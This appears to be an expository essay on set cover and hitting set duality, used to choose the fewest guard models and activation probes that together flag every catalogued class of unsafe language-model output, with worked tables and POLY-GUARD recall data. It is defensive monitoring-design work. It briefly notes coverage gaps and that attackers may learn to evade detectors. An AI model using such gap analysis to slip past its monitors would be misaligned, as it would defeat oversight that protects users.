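# Hitting set duality and the cost of finding the smallest set of detectors that flags every known class of unsafe model output

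## What does it mean for a set of detectors to cover every known class of unsafe output?

Set cover is a classical problem in combinatorics and computer science. Given a list of items and a collection of groups of those items, the task is to choose as few groups as possible so that every item belongs to at least one chosen group. For example, an airline faces this problem when it picks the fewest crew rosters that give every flight a crew. Hitting set is the same problem with the roles of items and groups swapped.

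A large language model, a program that writes text in reply to requests, can produce dangerous output, such as working malware or encouragement to self-harm. Developers run detectors alongside the model to catch this output. A detector here is any procedure that reads the model's output or its internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing text) and either flags the output or does not. Each detector catches some kinds of unsafe output and misses others. A developer with a list of the known kinds and a pool of detectors faces a case of set cover, which is to find the fewest detectors that together catch every kind on the list.

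### How a detector arrives at a yes or no

A guard model is a separate model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 4, which Meta designed to work with its Llama models, has 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the developer gives it a conversation and a list of unsafe categories and instructs it to write its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", on the first line and any violated categories on the second.

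A developer who wants a stricter or laxer detector can use a numerical score instead. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a page on an earlier version, describes using the probability for the guard model's first token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as a score for "unsafe" and comparing it with a threshold. The guard models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) have a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. On Aegis, a set of test prompts, the largest version had an F1 score (a combined measure of how much a detector catches and how often its flags are right) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another set, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Because the results differ this much, one guard model with two settings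 counts as two detectors when choosing a set.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. At every token, each layer of the model holds a long list of numbers. The simplest kind of probe has one learned weight for each number in the list of a single layer. It multiplies the numbers by their weights and adds up the products, which gives a score for that token, and then averages the scores over the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, add a constant to the average, squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ, and flag the text if the result exceeds a threshold τ. With x₁ to xₙ for the activations at the n tokens, w for the weights and b for the constant, the probe flags when

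σ((w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b) > τ.

They tested their probes on users' prompts rather than model outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for both. Their results informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

The developer sets the threshold. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, flag once the predicted probability of an unsafe answer passes 0.5, and note that users can change this threshold to make the model more or less cautious. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, score each token as the model produces it and flag at the first one above the threshold, so a developer can intervene partway through an answer.

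Developers also chain detectors together. In one arrangement that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe decides the cases where its score is very low or very high and passes the rest to a language model. The chain still gives a single yes or no for each text, so it can count as one detector.

### Catalogues of unsafe output

A class is one kind of unsafe output, and a catalogue is the list of all classes known when the detectors are chosen. Published catalogues vary widely in length. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades chat systems on 12 hazard categories in its AILuminate benchmark. The default list for Llama Guard has 14. SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, has 44. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 400 risk categories, drawn from over 150 policy documents in eight domains such as finance, law and education.

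Much of the difference comes from how finely the compilers divide the categories. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, merged the categories of ten earlier datasets and split the broad ones, so that "illegal activities" became narrower classes such as fraud and animal-related crimes. They then had GPT-4 sort the existing examples into the new classes. Four authors read the examples that did not fit and revised the list, repeating this until all four agreed that it needed no more changes. (Reported counts vary somewhat, and *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of why models refuse requests, gives 45 classes for the same benchmark.) Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, instead made their list coarser for GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations. They reduced 19 categories to 15 by merging those that often occur together, such as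 hate speech and discrimination.

Whether a set of detectors covers "everything known" therefore depends on the list. Suppose a detector catches 85% of the examples in a broad class of cybercrime. If the list split that class into phishing and malware, it might show that the detector catches nearly all of the phishing but less than half of the malware, a gap that the result for the broad class would hide.

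Catalogues also get longer as models take on new work. In October 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reported on a first draft that lists 25 ways AI agents, which act on a user's behalf in email or business software, can mishandle personal information. The draft's backers hope to turn it into tests in 2027. A developer who chose detectors before then to cover all twelve AILuminate categories could still be exposed to all 25 risks.

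### The firing table

Developers usually measure how well a detector does on a class by its recall, the share of the class's unsafe examples that it flags. If a detector flags 86 out of 100 malware examples, its recall on malware is 0.86. The developer sets a minimum recall in advance, say 0.8, and a detector fires on a class if its recall on that class is at least the minimum. This minimum is separate from the score threshold inside the detector, which determines whether the detector flags a single text.

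The firing table records the outcome, with a row for each class and a column for each detector. An entry is 1 if the detector fires on that class and 0 if it does not. Here is an invented example with six classes and five detectors.

| Class | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons instructions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Malware | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Self-harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
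| 4. Hate speech | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Private data | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Fraud | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A set of detectors is a covering set if, for every class, at least one detector in the set fires on it. In the table, every row then has a 1 in at least one of the chosen columns. A system using the set treats an output as unsafe if any of the detectors flags it. The set therefore catches at least as much of each class as the best single detector for that class, so a covering set reaches the minimum recall on every row.

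A set of detectors can catch enough of a class even if every detector in it has a 0 in that row. Two detectors that each catch 60% of the fraud examples both get a 0 in the fraud row, but if they mostly miss different examples, the pair may catch nearly all of them. The table can't record this, so a developer who relies on it will sometimes reject a pair that would have been good enough. The rows also overlap. Mo and colleagues found that 35% of the unsafe examples in GuardZoo belong to more than one class. A threatening message that gives out someone's home address could count as both hate speech and private data, and a detector that flags it gains recall in both rows.

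Sometimes no covering set exists. If the developer had to withdraw B and D from the pool, none of the remaining detectors (A, C and E) would flag fraud. A class that no detector flags is easy to spot as a row of zeros, so it makes sense to look for one before starting the search. If there is one, the developer has to find or build a detector for that class, lower the minimum recall, or accept the gap and search for a set that covers the remaining classes.

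### Why a developer wants few detectors

If any set of detectors covers every known class of unsafe output, the whole pool does too. The obvious reason to run fewer guard models is cost. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a second model could double the cost if that model is about as capable as the first. Users also have to wait while guard models run.

This argument is much weaker for probes, because a probe reuses numbers the main model already computes. Alfano and colleagues' probe has about 350,000 parameters. It reduced the rate of output by 0.6% with 64 people using the model at once, though it had an extra graphics processor to run on.

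False alarms are a reason that applies to both kinds. The set flags a harmless output if any of its detectors does. So its false alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags, is at least as high as that of its worst member and can be as high as the sum over all members. Five detectors with a rate of 1% each give a combined rate between 1% and 5%, depending on how much the harmless outputs they flag overlap. A service that blocks too many ordinary conversations becomes unusable, as Alfano and colleagues note. Each detector also needs retesting when the policy changes, and a probe generally needs retraining when the developer replaces the model whose activations it reads.

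The number of detectors is only a rough measure of all this, because a guard model can take thousands of times as much compute to run as a probe. But counting detectors is a reasonable place to start, and it gives the simplest version of the problem.

A single detector would be enough if it fired on every class. Mo and colleagues argue that a single guard model is poorly suited to this, because different threats call for different dividing lines between safe and unsafe, and training on all of them at once blurs those lines. Their own system sends each conversation to one or more of five specialised guard models. The evidence for their argument is thin on test data from the same sources as the training data, where their best system and the best single guard model after the same training both labelled 89.2% of conversations correctly as safe or unsafe. On data from other sources, their system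 did better, at 87.1% against 84.8%. The uneven performance of available guard models is a better reason to expect that developers will need several detectors. Kang and colleagues tested 19 of them and found that performance varies widely from one category of risk to another.

### Smallest and irreducible

In the six-class example, A fires on classes 1, 2 and 3 and B fires on classes 4, 5 and 6, so {A, B} is a covering set. No single detector covers all six classes, since even C, the broadest, fires on only four. So {A, B} is a smallest covering set, meaning one with the fewest detectors possible. It is also the only pair that covers every class. A covering pair must include A or E to catch self-harm and B or D to catch fraud. Besides {A, B}, three pairs meet both conditions, but {A, D} misses hate speech and private data, {B, E} misses weapons instructions and malware, and {D, E} misses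 weapons instructions and hate speech.

The set {C, D, E} also covers all six classes. Without C, no detector in the set fires on weapons instructions or hate speech. Without D, none fires on fraud, and without E, none fires on self-harm. The set is therefore an irreducible covering set, meaning that removing any detector would leave a class uncovered, yet it is larger than {A, B}. The difference in size can be far greater than one. With 44 classes, a pool might contain 44 specialists that each fire on a different class and one generalist that fires on all of them. The 44 specialists form an irreducible covering set, but the smallest covering set contains only the generalist.

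Irreducible sets are easy to find. We start with the whole pool, go through the detectors in any order, and remove each one if the others still in the set cover every class. If we keep a detector, there is some class that no other detector in the set flags. Later removals can't change that, so one pass is enough.

If the developer in the example checks the detectors in the order A, B, C, D, E, they drop A because the other four cover everything, then drop B, and then have to keep C, D and E. In the reverse order, they drop E, D and C and are left with {A, B}. So the method can find the smallest set, but only if the order is lucky, and the developer can't tell from the procedure whether it was.

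To find redundant detectors, the developer keeps a running count, for each class, of how many detectors in the current set flag it. The developer can remove a detector if every class it flags has a count of at least two. This means reading each entry of the table about three times, once to set up the counts, once to test the detector's column and once to update the counts after a removal. For 400 classes and 19 detectors, that is about 23,000 steps, which a computer finishes in a tiny fraction of a second.

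A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Dropping detectors one at a time runs in polynomial time, since doubling the size of the table only doubles the number of steps. The most obvious way to find the smallest covering set is to try every subset of the pool, but this does not run in polynomial time because each added detector doubles the number of subsets. Five detectors have 32 subsets, 13 of which cover all six classes. Twenty detectors have about a million subsets, and 50 have about a million billion.

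NP is the collection of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a covering set of at most ten detectors?" is in NP because a list of ten suitable detectors is such evidence, and a computer can check it by reading ten columns. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every question in NP. Finding the smallest covering set is NP-hard, and nobody has yet found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. NP-hardness describes how the work grows with table size across all possible tables, so a particular table may still be easy. The 19 guard models that Kang and colleagues tested have 524,288 subsets, few enough for an ordinary laptop to try them all.

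## Why are set cover and hitting set the same problem, and what does exchanging them show?

Reading the firing table by columns gives set cover, and reading it by rows gives hitting set. Mathematicians call these two problems dual, but they also use that word for two other relations that matter when choosing detectors. Linear programming duality gives a lower bound on the size of a covering set, and transversal duality links the covering sets to the groups of detectors whose joint failure would leave a class uncovered. All three start from the same table, so they are easy to confuse.

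### Exchanging rows and columns

Set cover and hitting set both start from some elements and a list of sets of those elements. Grobler and Siebertz state each problem with a limit k in *The PACE 2025 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge*, a report on a yearly contest for programs that solve hard problems. In set cover, the question is whether k or fewer of the sets together contain every element. In hitting set, the question is whether k or fewer of the elements include at least one from every set. The developer wants the smallest k for which the answer is yes.

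To read the six-class example as set cover, we take the classes as the elements. Each detector then gives the set of classes on which it fires:

- A = {1, 2, 3}
- B = {4, 5, 6}
- C = {1, 2, 4, 5}
- D = {2, 6}
- E = {3, 5}

The developer looks for columns whose classes make up the whole catalogue, as those of A and B do. To read the same table as hitting set, we take the detectors as the elements, and each class gives the set of detectors that fire on it:

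- weapons instructions: {A, C}
- malware: {A, C, D}
- self-harm: {A, E}
- hate speech: {B, C}
- private data: {B, C, E}
- fraud: {B, D}

The developer now has to choose at least one detector from each of these six sets. A and B are again enough, because every set contains A or B.

To prove that this always works, let J be any set of detectors. J solves the set cover problem if, for every class i, some detector j in J has i in its column set. J solves the hitting set problem if, for every class i, some detector j in J belongs to i's row set. Both conditions on i and j mean that the table has a 1 in row i and column j, so J solves either both problems or neither. The two problems therefore have the same solutions and the same smallest solution size. The proof doesn't depend on what the rows and columns stand for, and a table of this kind can represent any set cover or hitting set problem.

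Results about one problem therefore hold for the other. A polynomial-time method for hitting set would also solve set cover in polynomial time, because exchanging rows and columns takes no longer than copying the table. A method that always finds a hitting set at most twice the smallest size also finds set covers with the same guarantee. According to Grobler and Siebertz, two of the leading teams in the 2025 contest converted their hitting set inputs to set cover and used one solver for both problems.

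What does change is the meaning of the numbers in a theorem:

| In the firing table | In set cover | In hitting set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes (6) | number of elements | number of sets |
| Number of detectors (5) | number of sets | number of elements |
| Most classes that any detector fires on (4) | size of the largest set | most sets that share an element |
| Most detectors that fire on any class (3) | most sets that share an element | size of the largest set |

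Anyone looking up a result has to check whether it is stated for set cover or hitting set, because elements and sets swap roles between the two. For example, Grobler and Siebertz cite a method for hitting set that takes time proportional to about 2.04ᵏ, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the table, if every set has three elements. For a developer, this means that three detectors must fire on each class, however many classes each detector catches. The familiar guarantee for the greedy method depends on the number of elements in set cover, which is the number of sets in hitting set.

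The name "hitting set" has also changed its meaning. Richard Karp's 1972 list of hard problems includes one called Hitting Set, but Chen, Jiang and Zhu (2026) point out in *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* that Karp's version requires exactly one chosen element in every set and doesn't limit how many elements are chosen overall. Exchanging rows and columns turns that problem into exact cover, where the chosen sets cannot overlap. The detector set {A, B} meets Karp's condition because exactly one of the two fires on each class. If the developer withdraws B, {A, C, D} still covers every class, but no set of the remaining detectors meets Karp's condition. It would have to include D, the only one left that fires on fraud. But D also fires on malware, as do A and C, so neither of those could be included, and without them no detector fires on weapons instructions. A developer has no reason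 to forbid two detectors from catching the same class, so the version that requires at least one chosen element in every set is the right one here.

Reading by rows is also useful before any search. While the columns show broad detectors such as C, the rows show which classes leave little choice. Only B and D fire on fraud, for example. If a row has only one 1, the detector in that column must be chosen.

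### A lower bound from linear programming

A developer who has a covering set of, say, seven detectors will want to know whether six would be enough. Trying every set of six would answer this, but there is often a quicker way to prove that no smaller set covers every class.

We start by writing the problem as an integer program, which is a list of linear conditions on whole numbers. Each detector gets a variable that is 1 if the developer chooses it and 0 if not. For the example, the program is to minimise

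x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D + x_E

subject to one condition for each class:

- weapons instructions: x_A + x_C ≥ 1
- malware: x_A + x_C + x_D ≥ 1
- self-harm: x_A + x_E ≥ 1
- hate speech: x_B + x_C ≥ 1
- private data: x_B + x_C + x_E ≥ 1
- fraud: x_B + x_D ≥ 1

The relaxation of this program lets the variables be any nonnegative numbers instead of only 0 or 1. Choosing half a detector has no practical meaning, but computers can solve the relaxation in polynomial time. Every covering set satisfies the relaxed conditions, so the minimum of the relaxation can't be larger than the size of the smallest covering set.

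The relaxation has a partner, its linear programming dual, which has a variable for each class instead of each detector. The dual is to maximise

y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ + y₅ + y₆

with no variable below 0 and one condition for each detector:

- A: y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≤ 1
- B: y₄ + y₅ + y₆ ≤ 1
- C: y₁ + y₂ + y₄ + y₅ ≤ 1
- D: y₂ + y₆ ≤ 1
- E: y₃ + y₅ ≤ 1

We give each class a weight so that the classes any one detector flags weigh at most 1 in total. If a set of detectors covers every class, the total weight of all classes is at most the number of detectors in the set, because each detector accounts for at most 1.

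The same argument works for fractional choices. Take any x and y that meet their conditions. For each class i, the x values of the detectors that fire on it add up to at least 1, so multiplying yᵢ by that sum can't make it smaller. This gives

Σᵢ yᵢ ≤ Σᵢ yᵢ · (sum of xⱼ over detectors j that fire on i) = Σⱼ xⱼ · (sum of yᵢ over classes i on which j fires) ≤ Σⱼ xⱼ.

The middle equality sums the same products by column instead of by row, and the last step uses the dual's conditions. This result is called weak duality. Singla (2020), in *Strong Duality and Dual Fitting*, also proves strong duality, meaning that if the relaxation has a finite minimum, the dual's maximum equals it. Singla's version gives each set its own cost, and setting all the costs to 1 gives the programs above.

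Exchanging rows and columns gives the hitting set problem, in which the developer still chooses the fewest detectors and gets the same answer. The dual is a different problem that assigns weights to classes and maximizes their total. That maximum may be lower than the number of detectors needed.

The dual is easiest to use when every weight is 0 or 1. The classes with weight 1 then form a packing, meaning that no detector fires on more than one of them. A covering set needs a separate detector for each class in the packing. In the example, weapons instructions need A or C, and fraud needs B or D. These pairs have no detector in common, so every covering set has at least two detectors, and {A, B} is a smallest one. Anyone can check this proof by looking at two rows, without listing subsets.

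A packing can also show how many detectors are needed if the developer insists on keeping a particular one. Suppose the developer wants to keep C because it is the broadest detector. C fires on neither self-harm nor fraud, and no detector fires on both, so any covering set that contains C has at least three detectors. To cover the catalogue with fewer detectors than there are classes in a packing, the developer would have to add a detector that fires on at least two of those classes. In the example, a single detector could be enough only if it fired on both weapons instructions and fraud, and no detector in the pool does.

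Unfortunately, the largest packing is often smaller than the smallest covering set. Take three detectors and three classes, where each detector fires on a different pair of classes:

| Class | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each detector misses one class, so the smallest covering set has two detectors. But any two classes share a detector, so a packing has at most one class. The relaxation gives a better lower bound. Setting each x to ½ satisfies all three conditions with a total of 1.5, and setting each y to ½ satisfies the dual's conditions with the same total. By weak duality, 1.5 is the optimum of both. The number of detectors must be whole, so we can round 1.5 up to 2, which proves that two detectors are necessary.

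Rounding up doesn't always close the gap. Suppose there are four detectors and six classes, with a different pair of detectors firing on each class. A covering set can leave out only one detector, because leaving out two would miss the class that only those two flag. So the smallest covering set has three detectors. But setting each x to ½ satisfies the relaxation with a total of 2, so the lower bound it gives is at most 2.

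The gap can be much larger. Consider the 1,023 strings of ten 0s and 1s that contain at least one 1. Label one detector and one class with each string, and let a detector fire on a class if their labels have a 1 in the same position an odd number of times. Each detector fires on 512 classes, and 512 detectors fire on each class. If every x is 1/512, the total is 1023/512, just under 2. Yet the smallest covering set has ten detectors. The ten detectors with a single 1 in their labels cover every class, and any nine detectors miss at least one. All nine miss a class if its label satisfies nine linear conditions on ten bits, and some label other than all 0s always does. The table is contrived, but it shows that a low bound from the relaxation isn't good evidence that a much smaller covering set exists.

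The smallest covering set is at most d times the size of the largest packing, where d is the largest number of detectors that fire on any one class. Suppose we pick any class, add every detector that fires on it to a set, and repeat with a class that is still uncovered until none is left. The picked classes share no detectors, so they form a packing. If there are p of them, the set has at most d × p detectors, so the smallest covering set has between p and d × p. In the example, starting with weapons instructions adds A and C, and fraud then adds B and D. This gives a covering set of four and shows that at least two are needed. The range is narrow if few detectors fire on each class, but too wide to be much help if 15 out of 19 do.

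If exactly two detectors fire on each class, this procedure gives a covering set at most twice the smallest size. Hitting set with two elements in every set is called vertex cover. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two for vertex cover is NP-hard, a result listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

### Covering sets and joint failures

Mathematicians call a set that meets every set in a given list a transversal, and they call it minimal if removing any element would make it miss one. When the list consists of the rows of the firing table, the transversals are the covering sets and the minimal transversals are the irreducible covering sets. As Elbassioni (2026), in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*, sets out, the rows and the minimal transversals are two ways of writing the same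 yes-or-no function. In the example, the function takes a set of detectors and returns "yes" if the set covers every class. Written by rows, the condition is

(A or C) and (A or E) and (B or C) and (B or D).

We can leave out malware and private data. Any set that includes A or C to catch weapons instructions also catches malware, and any set that includes B or C to catch hate speech also catches private data. The first two brackets together mean "A, or both C and E", and the last two mean "B, or both C and D". Combining them gives four possibilities:

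(A and B) or (A and C and D) or (B and C and E) or (C and D and E).

The irreducible covering sets are AB, ACD, BCE and CDE. Each of the other nine covering sets contains at least one of them.

Now we treat these four sets as a new list and find its minimal transversals, the irreducible sets of detectors that include at least one from each. They are AC, AE, BC and BD, which are the rows for weapons instructions, self-harm, hate speech and fraud. Taking minimal transversals twice brings back the original rows, except the two that contain a shorter row. *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs* (Mary, 2026) describes this as a well-known property of every such list.

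To see why it holds, suppose the developer runs the whole pool and a group F of detectors fails. If F includes at least one detector from every covering set, the remaining detectors can't cover every class, since otherwise they would be a covering set that F misses. If F misses some covering set, that set still works and covers every class. So F includes a detector from every covering set exactly when its failure leaves some class uncovered. That happens exactly when F contains all the detectors that fire on some class, which is a whole row. The groups of this kind from which no detector can be dropped are the rows that contain no shorter row.

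The pairs AC, AE, BC and BD are therefore the weak points of the full pool. The developer can lose any one detector and still cover the catalogue, but losing both A and C leaves weapons instructions uncovered. A detector might fail because its server is down, because an attacker has learned to evade it, or because a new version of the main model has made a probe's weights useless. "Uncovered" means that no remaining detector reaches the minimum recall, though they may still catch some of the examples.

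Each detector in an irreducible covering set is, by definition, the only one in the set that fires on some class, so losing any detector leaves at least one class uncovered. This is true whatever the size of the set. If the developer runs only {A, B}, losing either one leaves three classes uncovered. {C, D, E} has one more detector but is no safer in this respect. To keep every class covered after one failure, the developer has to require at least two detectors for each class, which means replacing the 1 on the right of each condition in the integer program with a 2. In the example, this would require all five detectors, because four of the classes have only two detectors each and those four pairs together include all five.

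The weak points are easy to find by deleting every row that contains another row. Listing all the irreducible covering sets can be much harder, because there can be so many. If a table has 20 rows, one for each class, and each class has its own separate pair of detectors, there are 2²⁰ irreducible covering sets, or about a million. The list is useful when detectors differ in cost, because the cheapest covering set is always irreducible if every detector costs something.

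Because of this, theorists compare the time a method takes with N, the combined size of the table and the finished list. Nobody knows a method whose time is always polynomial in N. The best general method, which Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published in 1996, takes slightly more than polynomial time, because its exponent grows slowly with N. Elbassioni proved that both algorithms in their paper take more than polynomial time on some inputs, but notes that in practice they run much faster than their theoretical limits suggest. Mary describes easier cases, including tables where the number of detectors that fire on any class stays below a fixed limit.

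*An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, October 2026) gives a proof, found by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that no method can run in time polynomial in N if the exponential time hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above 0. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". Two weeks after the paper was published, OpenAI disproved the hypothesis, as the blog Computational Complexity reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), which adds that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true.

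There is still good reason to believe the conclusion here. Kobayashi and colleagues showed how to turn any 3SAT problem into a table and a partial list of minimal transversals, where the list is incomplete exactly if the 3SAT problem has a solution. A method polynomial in N would therefore solve 3SAT in a time whose exponent grows only slightly faster than n^(2/3). OpenAI's algorithm is much slower, with an exponent only a little below n. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to an older, weaker hypothesis that they still consider plausible, which rules out any exponent of the form n^(1−ε) with a fixed ε above 0. If it holds, the construction by Kobayashi and colleagues again rules out a method polynomial in N.

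Pools of detectors are usually too small for this to matter. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models, few enough for a program to check every subset and keep the irreducible covering sets.

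## What does a real table of guard-model results give?

POLY-GUARD, the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, gives the recall of 19 guard models in 12 areas, which is enough to fill in a firing table. Finding the smallest covering set by hand then takes three simple rules. This set has one or two models if the minimum recall required to cover an area is 55% or lower. If the minimum is above 56.1%, no set covers all 12 areas.

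### Three rules that shrink the table

If only one detector fires on a class, every covering set contains that detector, and we call it forced. We add it to the set, then delete its column and the rows of all the classes it fires on.

Some classes don't need a detector chosen specifically for them, as with malware and private data in the six-class example. In general, we can delete a class if its detectors include all those of some other class.

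We can also delete a detector if another one fires on all of its classes. Replacing the narrower detector with the broader one in any covering set leaves every class covered and doesn't make the set larger. So this rule may discard some of the smallest covering sets, but never all of them. If detectors differ in cost, the deletion is safe only when the broader one costs no more.

Each deletion can open the way to another, so we repeat the rules until none applies. In the six-class example, no detector can go at the start. D, for instance, fires on malware and fraud, and no other detector catches both. But once we delete the rows for malware and private data, D is useful only for fraud, which B also catches, and E only for self-harm, which A also catches. Deleting D and E leaves a much smaller table:

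| Class | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Now A is the only detector for self-harm and B is the only one for fraud, so both must be chosen. Together they cover all four rows. Applying the rules therefore proves that {A, B} is a smallest covering set without trying any combinations.

They don't always get this far. In the earlier table with detectors P, Q and R, no detector is forced, no class makes another unnecessary, and no detector catches everything that another does. A program then has to pick a detector, see what follows, and come back to try the alternative.

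Applying the rules takes little computation. A table with 400 classes and 19 detectors has 79,800 pairs of rows and 171 pairs of columns. Comparing every pair once takes about 1.6 million steps, which a computer can do in well under a second.

### Nineteen guard models in twelve domains

To build POLY-GUARD, Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn policy documents into more than 1,000 specific rules. Language models with weak or no safety training then wrote examples that break each rule. A model made matching harmless examples by changing each unsafe text as little as possible while giving it a harmless purpose, such as raising awareness of a danger. The dataset has more than 100,000 posts, questions, instructions, conversations and other texts, about half of them harmless.

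They then ran 19 guard models with default settings, including five versions of Meta's Llama Guard, two of IBM's Granite Guardian, and services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Their main results cover eight domains. They split social media into three parts, and regulation and human resources (HR) into two each, for a total of 12 categories. We can treat these categories as classes for now, though each is much broader than a class usually is.

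Five of the models matter most for the covering sets below. Their recall, in per cent, was:

| Domain | Granite Guardian 3B | Granite Guardian 5B | WildGuard | LlamaGuard 2 | Aegis Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media: messaging and posting | 81.6 | 65.5 | 85.1 | 36.3 | 70.6 |
| Social media: communities | 86.7 | 71.8 | 88.3 | 49.0 | 77.9 |
| Social media: streaming | 82.5 | 61.4 | 87.8 | 42.8 | 70.7 |
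| Regulation: EU AI Act | 79.3 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 53.4 | 62.4 |
| Regulation: GDPR (EU privacy law) | 87.8 | 80.0 | 90.2 | 60.2 | 81.6 |
| HR: service companies | 89.1 | 80.4 | 72.3 | 38.6 | 74.4 |
| HR: customer-facing companies | 87.3 | 77.6 | 67.0 | 38.7 | 67.9 |
| Finance | 86.0 | 74.3 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 60.9 |
| Law | 74.3 | 50.7 | 63.8 | 86.6 | 36.2 |
| Education | 84.4 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 55.1 |
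| Code | 54.6 | 50.9 | 50.3 | 36.0 | 56.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 90.0 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 80.8 |

In every domain except cybersecurity, one of these five has the highest recall of all 19. In cybersecurity, LLM Guard, which uses GPT-4o, is slightly ahead with 90.2%. MDJudge 1, Azure Content Safety and OpenAI's older moderation service stay below 15% in every domain, so they cover no domain at any minimum recall a developer is likely to set.

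### The minimum recall decides the answer

At a minimum of 50%, Granite Guardian 3B, Granite Guardian 5B and WildGuard each fire on all 12 domains, so any one of them is a smallest covering set.

At 55%, only Aegis Defensive fires on code, so every covering set must include it. It also fires on every other domain except law. Five models fire on law (LlamaGuard 2, LlamaGuard 4, WildGuard, Granite Guardian 3B and LLM Guard), and adding any one of them gives a covering set of two.

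At 60%, the code row contains only zeros and no covering set exists. The developer can still look for a set that covers the remaining domains, and the rules again find one without any search:

| Minimum recall | Domains that no model reaches | Smallest set for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | one: Granite Guardian 3B, Granite Guardian 5B or WildGuard |
| 55% | none | two: Aegis Defensive and any of five others |
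| 60% | code | one: Granite Guardian 3B or WildGuard |
| 70% | code | one: Granite Guardian 3B |
| 75% | code | two: Granite Guardian 3B and LlamaGuard 2 |
| 80% | code, EU AI Act | two: Granite Guardian 3B and LlamaGuard 2 |
| 85% | code, EU AI Act, education | three: Granite Guardian 3B, LlamaGuard 2 and WildGuard |
| 90% | all but GDPR and cybersecurity | two: WildGuard and any of three others |

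At 75%, 80% and 85%, every model in the set is forced. At 85%, for example, only WildGuard flags messaging and streaming, only Granite Guardian 3B flags finance and HR, and only LlamaGuard 2 flags law.

Raising the minimum recall can turn a 1 into a 0 but never the reverse, so with a fixed list of domains, the smallest covering set stays the same size, grows, or ceases to exist. The size in the table falls from two to one between 55% and 60% only because code drops off the list. The two models at 90% together cover only two domains. The size of a covering set therefore means little unless the developer also states the minimum recall and the classes left out.

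Recall also doesn't measure how many harmless texts a model flags. LlamaGuard 2 has the best recall on law, but it also flags about nine in ten harmless law requests.

The search takes no effort here, so the result is only as reliable as the entries, and several of them are very close to the cut-off. Granite Guardian 3B misses the 55% cut-off on code by 0.4 percentage points. Had it reached 55%, it would have covered all 12 domains alone. It misses the 75% cut-off on law by 0.7 points, and reaching it would also have reduced the answer from two models to one.

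### What a broad domain hides

The code column combines biased code, such as a program that marks down job applicants because of their religion, with insecure code, which contains known security flaws. Kang and colleagues tested each kind as requests alone and as conversations that include the model's answer, and the figure for code is the average of the four results. Aegis Defensive averaged 56.1%, but it caught 88% and 90% of the biased code and only 20% and 27% of the insecure code.

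If code is split into two rows, Granite Guardian 3B no longer covers everything at a minimum of 50%, because it averages 77% on biased code and 33% on insecure code. Only LlamaGuard 3 1B and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail average more than 50% on insecure code, and neither covers the other domains. The developer now needs two models, for instance Granite Guardian 3B and Bedrock Guardrail. At a minimum of 55%, no model covers insecure code, so no set of models covers every row.

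Scores on social media rules are similarly uneven. Kang and colleagues divide Instagram's rules into 23 categories and report every model's F1 score in each. Aegis Defensive scores 0.88 on harassment of protected groups but 0.32 on misrepresenting one's identity. Granite Guardian 3B, the best model on misrepresentation, scores only 0.60.

The law results let us solve a table with narrow categories. Three of their seven sources, the Texas Bar, the National Center for State Courts and the UK judiciary, together have 36 categories and 370 unsafe requests. Suppose a model must flag at least 80% of a category's unsafe requests to count as detecting that category. In one category, no model flags more than 20% of the requests, so we set that category aside. LlamaGuard 2 detects 33 of the other 35 and is the only model that detects several of them, so any set of models that covers all 35 must include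 it.

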